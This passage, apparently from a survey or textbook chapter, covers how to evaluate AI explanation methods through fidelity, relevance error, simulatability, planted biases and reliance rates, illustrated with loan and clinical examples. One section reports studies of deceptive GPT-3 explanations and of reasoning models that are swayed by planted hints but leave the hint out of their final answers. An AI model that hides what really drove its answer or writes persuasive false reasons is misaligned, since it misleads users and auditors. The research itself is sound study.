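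The points sheet also contains an arithmetic inconsistency. In the discriminatory version printed in the paper's appendix, the points for the woman's details add up to 243, above the pass mark of 210, but the sheet lists her total as 201 and she is refused. Anyone who added up the points therefore had a reason to object that was unrelated to gender.

The experiment also didn't involve a company choosing between explanations. It shows that the selection John-Mathews describes could happen, and his reasoning about why it would happen is plausible even without the data. His argument is strongest against letting companies decide what customers learn by testing explanations on users. The legal experts who spoke to State and colleagues had noticed the same weakness, saying that counterfactuals please customers but don't help to assess discrimination.

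Some people don't notice discrimination even when the explanation mentions gender. Among people who saw the points sheet or the SHAP chart, 78% of those with a higher-education qualification wanted to contest the discriminatory refusal, and 47% wanted to contest the other refusal. Among those without such a qualification, the figures were 36% and 32%. This less educated group objected more often to the use of an algorithm at all, and less often to how it had calculated the result. A bank that relied on complaints to find discrimination would therefore receive fewer of them from less educated people, who may have the most to lose.

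John-Mathews suggests two remedies. Regulators could define what an explanation must reveal and have auditors examine it, whatever users think of it. Alternatively, developers could keep testing explanations on users but also simulate a discriminatory decision and check whether the explanation makes people object more. This simulation would have exposed the counterfactuals' weakness. But developers would have to repeat it for every kind of discrimination and every group of readers, and a company that profits from fewer complaints has little reason to do so.

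### Reasons written by language models

A language model can easily write a fluent reason for any answer, including a false one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) measured how such reasons affect people's beliefs. In the experiment, 1,192 people each rated how true 20 statements were, which were either news headlines or trivia. They then received feedback from an AI system and could change their ratings. About half the feedback was deceptive. Some people saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

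Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. They also strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more than a wrong verdict alone did. People who did well on a test of careful thinking weren't necessarily better protected. But people were less convinced when the reason given didn't logically support the verdict. That fits the maze experiments, since readers can spot a gap in the logic as they read but have to look elsewhere to check a fact.

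The trivia results should be read with some caution. The paper labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who believed that explanation was correct. If other items had the same fault, the results would overstate how persuasive deception was. The researchers also used only explanations that had passed their quality checks, so the results describe well-made deception, not GPT-3's average output.

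Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found in *When AI Persuades* that over 200 people given persuasive explanations trusted wrong answers nearly as much as right ones.

Explanations can also mislead people when nobody is trying to deceive them, because a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. "Reasoning models" write out their working before they answer, and people naturally read this text as a record of how the model got there. To test whether it is, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a misleading hint, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. If the question is about chemistry and the reasoning cites only chemistry, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the chemistry looks sound.

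*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used this kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. In the 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the answer, it looked for a mention of the hint in both the model's working, or "thinking" text, and the final answer that a user would normally read.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of influenced cases |
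|---|---|
| Only in the thinking text | 55.4% |
| In both the thinking text and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Reading only the answers would have revealed the hint in about 33 of every 100 cases, and reading the thinking text as well would have revealed it in about 88. The thinking text is therefore far more informative, though still incomplete. It also takes longer to read, and a company using such a model can choose not to show it. For example, a bank's assistant might receive an application with a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The customer might then get a letter that gives her debt as the reason, while the thinking text records that the note was the deciding factor.

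The rates varied widely between models and kinds of hint, so no single figure describes language models in general. Hint tests also detect only the influences that researchers plant, so a model that mentions every hint may still leave out other influences on its answer. Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is faithful.

A misleading explanation matters less when the reader can check the answer another way. If a model solves an equation, anyone can check the solution by substituting it, so it doesn't matter whether a hint helped the model. An applicant refused by a bank can't check the bank's assistant this way, so she depends on an auditor who can rerun it without details such as her postcode.

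## How to evaluate an explanation method across the trade-off

An auditor who can rerun a bank's model can check whether a single letter explaining a loan decision is true, but it is harder to choose a method for generating thousands of these letters. The bank needs to know how often the method's explanations are wrong, whether customers understand them, and whether loan officers make better decisions with them. The answers may change with the length of the explanations.

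### The curve from simple to complete

Gilpin and colleagues propose evaluating a method along the whole trade-off curve, from its most interpretable explanation to its most complete, rather than at a single point. With LIME, a researcher could allow one component, then two, then three, and measure at each limit how closely the weighted sum matches the model. Repeating this for a second method would show where each is better. One might give better one-line explanations and the other better full-page ones, so a bank that compared them at only one length could choose the wrong method.

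Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, plotted part of such a curve. They compared LIME with two methods of their own on four datasets, raising the limit on explanation length from one component to eight. They measured error as, roughly, how often the model gives different outputs for cases that look the same according to the explanation. Their methods' error fell with every added component on all four datasets. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, LIME's error didn't fall steadily. It was about twice that of one of their methods at five components and about four times as large at eight. Adding components therefore made that method more reliable but not LIME, and a test at only one length would have missed this difference.

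The number of components is only a rough measure of interpretability. In the alien experiments, an unfamiliar term slowed readers down more than an extra line did, so two explanations of equal length can differ in difficulty. A curve meant to describe interpretability needs results from tests with readers as well as the number of components.

### Tests with and without people

Most of the studies that Gilpin and colleagues surveyed evaluated explanations in one of four ways: comparing them with the model's outputs, trying them on a substitute task, checking whether they exposed a bias in the model, or asking people to evaluate them. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use. In some, the intended users do their real work, such as doctors diagnosing patients. In others, people do a simplified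 task, so researchers can recruit members of the public. The rest involve no people and use a formal stand-in for explanation quality, such as the number of rules in a list.

The two schemes fit together like this:

| Test | No people | Simplified task | Real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the model | A computer compares the outputs of the explanation and the model | | |
| Substitute task | A computer compares a saliency map with the effect of covering each part of the image | | |
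| Planted bias | A computer checks whether the explanation points to the planted input | People say which of several models are biased | Auditors look for bias in a model under review |
| Human evaluation | | People predict the model's output or rate the explanation | Loan officers decide on applications |

Gilpin and colleagues' human tests cover whether an explanation seems reasonable, whether it helps people predict the model's behavior and whether it helps them see a bias. The tests don't measure the quality of people's decisions.

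Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher who claims to fit small decision trees better can rely on a computer test, provided earlier experiments have shown that people can use small trees. A researcher who claims to help loan officers has to test the method with loan officers, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

Researchers need substitute tasks because some explanations, such as saliency maps, make no prediction to compare with the model's output. They can instead compare a map with the results of occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time. If sᵢ is the map's value for part *i*, the score is the correlation between sᵢ and the size of the change

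Δᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part *i* covered).

Because this benchmark changes one part at a time, it is slow to compute and misses interactions between parts. In the loan case, correcting the refused applicant's income and debt together raises her score by 0.06 more than the sum of the two separate effects. An explanation could agree perfectly with the benchmark and still omit this interaction.

Gilpin and colleagues also mention studies that compare a network's attention with the parts of an image that people look at. That comparison measures only plausibility, and Freiesleben and König criticise papers that rely on it.

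### When fidelity misses the applicant

For decisions, fidelity is the share of *n* cases in which the explanation *g* gives the same output as the model *f*:

Fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't. When the outputs are scores, researchers usually average the squared differences instead, so a lower figure is better. Both figures depend on which cases are included, as the example of the two towns showed, and neither measures whether the explanation describes how the model actually produced its outputs.

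An average can also hide an error in the case being explained. Suppose LIME's weighted sum comes within 0.02 of the bank's model on nearly all the variants of the refused applicant's form but gives 0.72 for the form she sent in. Its fidelity would be excellent, but it would wrongly imply that she got the loan.

Koriche and colleagues found that LIME regularly misses in this way, although usually by less. They trained a neural network on each of 16 datasets and explained ten outputs from each network. In all 160 cases, LIME's weighted sum of five components failed to reproduce the output it was explaining. The average gap per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783, on a scale from −1 to +1. In 7 of the 80 cases that involved a yes-or-no decision, the gap was larger than 1. The two answers are coded as −1 and +1, so a gap that large is enough to put the explanation on the wrong side of zero, though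 it is not necessarily more than the distance between the answers, as Koriche and colleagues claim.

Their own methods are limited to weighted sums that give exactly the right output for the explained case. LIME has no such restriction, so it sometimes finds a sum that fits the variants better. On COMPAS, its average error was 0.094, against 0.104 for the stricter method that searches for the best possible sum. Across the 160 cases, LIME's advantage in fidelity grew as its output for the explained case got further from the right one (the correlation was 0.92). A developer who ranked the methods by fidelity alone would therefore have favored LIME for giving the wrong output for the explained case.

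To measure what this costs the reader, Koriche and colleagues use "relevance error". For a yes-or-no decision it is

P[f(z) ≠ f(x) | w·z = w·x]

Here *x* is the explained case, *w* is the list of weights, and *z* is another case with the same weighted sum, so the explanation treats the two as equivalent. Relevance error is the probability that the model's decisions on *x* and *z* differ. A simpler version uses a list of reasons instead of weights. For example, a lender might approve an applicant and cite her income above 65,000 and her low debt payments. If the lender refuses 2% of the other applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

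LIME had a higher relevance error than the exact method on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. On a credit approval dataset, the two had almost the same fidelity error (0.108 and 0.107), but LIME's relevance error was 0.043, compared with 0.007 for the exact method. On the four datasets where the researchers varied the number of variants, their methods did better with 100 variants than LIME did with 100,000.

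Koriche and colleagues designed both the best-scoring methods and the measure used to score them, and results varied widely between individual cases. On COMPAS, for instance, LIME's relevance error averaged 0.137 with a standard deviation of 0.239. But even someone who rejects their measure can object to an explanation that gives the wrong result for the case it explains. The bank can catch this fault by running the weighted sum on the applicant's real form before sending the letter.

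### Predicting a model and working with it

Simulatability has almost the same formula as fidelity, with a person's prediction *hᵢ* in place of the explanation's output:

Simulatability = (1/n) Σ 1[hᵢ = f(xᵢ)]

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest testing an explanation by forward simulation, in which the reader has to predict what the model will do, even if the model is wrong. They also suggest counterfactual simulation, in which the reader sees an input, an output and an explanation and says what would have to change to produce a different output.

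A high score for predicting decisions means little without a baseline. If a bank refuses 70% of its applicants, someone who has read nothing can score 70% by always predicting a refusal. Researchers should subtract the score of a similar group that had no explanation. They should also test readers on new cases, because a letter that begins "we have refused your application because" already states the decision in that case.

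*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether developers can use tests like this to predict what will happen when people make decisions. The study used a simulated AI that classified 24 photographs of meals by whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time. Some of its explanations showed four photographs of meals it had classed as similar, and people had to work out the pattern themselves. Others listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

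In one online experiment, participants saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's answer. The researchers analysed the results of 183 people. In another experiment, participants judged the meals themselves, using the AI's recommendation and explanation. People who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session, and rated them.

People predicting the AI's decisions said they trusted and preferred the photographs, while people making their own decisions said they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. But those making their own decisions were better at recognising the AI's mistakes when they had the photographs. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a person could see the mistake by comparing the meal with the four supposedly similar ones.

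A developer who relied on ratings from the decision task would therefore have chosen the lists, which were worse for catching mistakes. Ratings from the prediction task happened to favour the photographs, but a developer who saw only those ratings would have wrongly expected users to like the photographs.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. People who have to predict an AI's answer must study its explanation, but someone judging a meal can ignore it, and people often avoid mental work when they can. The researchers also watched people in person as they made decisions and talked through their reasoning. They warn that thinking aloud may make people try harder than usual, so interviews like these can overstate how closely people will study an explanation in practice.

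The results of the two experiments differed most clearly in what people trusted and preferred, so the study doesn't show that prediction scores are useless. The study also used a simulated AI, and members of the public judging meals have less at stake than loan officers. Still, the experiments are good evidence against choosing an explanation for loan officers based on how well it works for people who have no decision to make.

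### Planting a bias

Researchers rarely know which biases a real model has, so they can't easily tell whether an explanation has missed one. They can instead test the explanation method on a model built to have a known bias. Gilpin and colleagues describe such a test for concept activation vectors, a method that measures how strongly a network responds internally to a concept that people recognise. In the test, researchers trained several versions of an image classifier on pictures with captions that named the object. The captions were more reliable in some versions than in others, so some networks learned to rely on the caption and others on the picture. Separate tests established which networks depended on captions. A faithful explanation should show a strong response to captions in those networks and a weak one in the others.

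Gilpin and colleagues give no formula for this test, but a simple score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

D = (biased models flagged / all biased models) − (clean models flagged / all clean models)

Suppose a bank trains 20 loan models that use postcodes and 20 that don't. If an explanation method points to postcodes in 18 of the first group and 5 of the second, it scores 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The subtraction matters because a method that pointed to postcodes every time would detect all 20 biased models but be worthless, so it should score 1 − 1 = 0.

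A good score applies only to the kind of bias that the researchers planted. A method that detects a model's direct use of postcodes may miss a model that achieves much the same effect by combining the applicant's phone company and employer. Customers may also overlook a bias that a computer can detect in the same explanation, as many people did in John-Mathews's loan experiment. The bank should therefore repeat the test with the people who will read its letters.

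### Measuring reliance with two numbers

A loan officer can go wrong by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, so a test of appropriate reliance needs two rates:

a = right recommendations accepted / all right recommendations

r = wrong recommendations rejected / all wrong recommendations

Over-reliance is 1 − *r*. Buçinca and colleagues call the opposite fault self-reliance, and its rate is 1 − *a*. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, the officer's overall accuracy on yes-or-no decisions is

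p × a + (1 − p) × r

The loan officer made 82 correct decisions in 100 both with and without explanations, but *a* was higher with explanations (0.925, up from 0.875) and *r* was lower (0.40, down from 0.60).

That tie depends on the model being right 80% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time and her habits stayed the same, she would be right about 86% of the time without explanations and 90% with them. If the model were right only 60% of the time, she would be right 76.5% of the time without explanations and 71.5% with them. A trial with an unrealistic share of mistakes can therefore favour the wrong version. Researchers often include many mistakes to have enough to study, so they should publish both rates and let others calculate the accuracy for their own systems.

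Measuring the rates also requires knowing which recommendations were right. Buçinca and colleagues knew the fat content of every meal in their experiments. A bank never finds out whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so it is easier for the bank to measure whether loan officers catch factual mistakes than whether they catch bad predictions.

### Four trees for one loan model

An invented example shows how these measures can conflict. A bank fits four decision trees to its loan model and tests them on 1,000 applications. The trees have 3, 7, 15 and 31 leaves, the end points where a tree gives its answer. Customers then use each tree to predict the model's decisions and rate their trust in the explanation from 1 to 7.

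| Leaves | Tree matches the model | Readers predict the model | Difference | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 78% | 4 points | 5.8 |
| 7 | 88% | 81% | 7 points | 5.5 |
| 15 | 93% | 76% | 17 points | 5.0 |
| 31 | 96% | 64% | 32 points | 4.1 |

The bank will publish the tree with 3 leaves if it chooses by trust, the one with 7 if it chooses by readers' predictions, and the one with 31 if it chooses by fidelity.

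A reader who followed a tree perfectly would predict the model's output correctly as often as the tree does, so the fourth column roughly measures how much accuracy people lose through misreading. Going from 3 leaves to 7 adds 6 points of fidelity, and readers lose only 3 of them to misreading. Going from 7 to 15 adds another 5 points, but readers lose 10. The largest tree is therefore the most complete description of the model, but these customers predict the model least accurately when they use it. Trust ratings fall as fidelity rises, so customers have the most confidence in the tree that misdescribes the model most often.

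The bank would need a fairly large experiment to be sure which tree is best for readers. It would need about 1,450 independent predictions for each tree for the gap between 78% and 81% to be twice its standard error. If each person made 24 predictions, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, the bank would need at least 240 people for the four trees, and more in practice because one person's predictions aren't independent. The bank could save money by using a computer to discard poor trees before it recruits anyone.

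The 7-leaf tree seems a reasonable choice for customers until the bank looks at who the 1,000 applicants are. Suppose 100 of them are self-employed. The tree matches the model on only 60 of these, and on 820 of the other 900:

| Applicants | Matched by the 7-leaf tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 820 of 900 | 91% |
| All | 880 of 1,000 | 88% |

The self-employed are a tenth of the applicants but account for a third of the tree's 120 mistakes. A self-employed applicant who read the tree perfectly would still predict the model's decision correctly just 60% of the time. With only 100 cases, the true rate could easily be 50% or 70%, but even 70% would be far below the rate for everyone else.

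Neither the trust ratings nor the average for readers' predictions would reveal this problem. The bank has to choose the groups that might matter before it looks at the results, then calculate fidelity separately for each. If it keeps the 7-leaf tree, it could add one sentence saying that the tree is often wrong about self-employed people. That would give other readers little extra to read and would warn the people at risk not to rely on the tree.

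### Measuring what happens in use

Even a tree that passes all these tests may not help an applicant who has no way to challenge the decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend judging an explanation by its effect on the real task, such as whether people find more errors, learn new facts or discriminate less. They also propose a demanding baseline, which is how well people do with human-written explanations.

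Medicine has more evaluations with professional users than lending does. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews 31 of them, all published after 2017 in leading journals and conferences. Clinicians' views of the explanations were positive in 20 studies and neutral in the other 11.

They classify all of these studies as tests of real experts on real tasks. But 16 of the studies used surveys as their main method, and a doctor who fills in a questionnaire about an explanation isn't doing the real task. Some of those surveys had doctors work through cases, but many results concern what doctors thought of a system.

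Several of the studies show that users' opinions alone can make a system look more helpful than it is. In one, 116 clinicians used a system that helped to diagnose skin cancer. Explanations increased their confidence and trust but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. In another, explanations of a heart patient's risk made clinicians more confident without changing their decisions. A study of neurological disorders found that clinicians who considered the system more explainable tended to do worse with it.

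Other studies found a benefit that a questionnaire would have missed. Radiologists learned false lessons from an inaccurate AI that gave no explanations, and explanations reduced this "false learning". Doctors who used a tool for predicting complications after surgery became better at sorting patients by risk, with a net improvement of 12% for kidney injury and 16% for the need for intensive care.

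The samples were small, with a median of about 16 participants, and only nine studies had 30 or more. In a group of 16, one person's answer changes the result by about 6 percentage points. Gambetti and colleagues also point out that the evaluations focused on clinicians, although the decisions affect patients. Only 12 of the 31 research teams had asked clinicians what they needed before building the system.

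Gambetti and colleagues recommend first identifying the people involved and what each needs, then agreeing on the problem the system should solve. Developers would then build a prototype, and evaluate and revise it until it met criteria fixed in advance. The evaluation would cover technical accuracy, effects on users and their work, and legal and ethical questions such as accountability. Gambetti and colleagues didn't test this procedure, so the support for it comes from the faults they found in existing studies.

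For a bank, an evaluation in use would track at least three outcomes:

- **Errors caught.** The bank could place test applications with known mistakes among an officer's real ones and count how many she finds. It should assign officers at random to work with or without explanations, which SalesCorp's before-and-after comparison didn't do.
- **Decisions contested.** The number of complaints can mislead, so the bank needs an independent team to recheck a random sample of refusals. It can then count how many of the wrongly refused applicants contested the decision and how many got it changed.
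- **Who benefits.** The bank should calculate the first two results separately for different groups of customers.

The third of these can change the verdict. In another invented example, an independent team finds 100 refusals that relied on an incorrect record. Half of the applicants have a university degree. With two versions of the letter, these are the numbers who contest the refusal and get it corrected:

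| Applicants | Old letter | New letter |
|---|---|---|
| With a degree (50) | 10 | 23 |
| Without a degree (50) | 10 | 9 |
| All (100) | 20 | 32 |

The new letter corrects 12 more mistakes overall, but people without a degree gain nothing from it. The bank might keep the letter and let customers talk to someone who can explain it. It should then measure that service too.

The most useful test of an explanation method may be to compare it with a simpler procedure. Gambetti and colleagues describe three versions of a system for diagnosing diabetes. Clinicians found the version based on existing medical guidelines easiest to understand, followed by machine learning with explanations and then machine learning without them. A test of only the two machine-learning versions would have shown that explanations helped, but not that the guideline version was even easier to understand.

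### Does a curve leave the choice open?

Critics can object that a curve isn't enough to decide which explanation to use. In the tree example, the bank measured four trees in three ways, and a different tree came out best each time. Gilpin and colleagues describe how to compare methods along the trade-off and encourage varied measures that suit an explanation's purpose, but they don't give a rule for choosing a point on the curve.

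The objection is correct, but a single score has the same problem, and it is harder to see. A bank that reports only fidelity has already favoured readers who can follow a tree with 31 leaves. The curve at least shows customers and regulators what the bank gave up by choosing one tree over another.

It can also rule out some options. For customers who want to predict the model, the trees with 15 and 31 leaves are worse than the 7-leaf tree because they are longer and lead to more mistakes. For an auditor with a computer, length hardly matters, so he should take the largest tree or use the model itself. Doshi-Velez and Kim list task features that probably affect the choice, including how much time people have, how expert they are, and whether they need to understand one decision or a general pattern. They present these as hypotheses for experiments to test.

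Once the reader and the task are clear, a minimum standard can narrow the choice. Suppose a regulator requires an explanation to match the model in at least 85% of cases in every large group of customers, and asks banks to choose, from the explanations that pass, the one with which readers predict best. The 3-leaf tree fails because it matches only 82% overall, so it must fall below 85% in at least one group. The 7-leaf tree fails because it matches the model in too few cases among the self-employed. If the 15-leaf tree matches the model for 87 of the 100 self-employed applicants and passes for everyone else, banks would choose it, even though readers predict 5 points worse with it on average. The regulator might decide that this loss is too large and allow the 7-leaf tree with a warning instead.

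Measurement cannot settle whether those 5 points are worth more than protection for the self-employed, because that is a judgement about whose mistakes matter most. But an evaluation can stop the bank from making that judgement unnoticed. If the bank set the standard after seeing the results, it could choose 80% to keep its most trusted tree, or measure only the overall average to keep the 7-leaf one. The regulator should therefore set the standard and name the groups before the tests begin.
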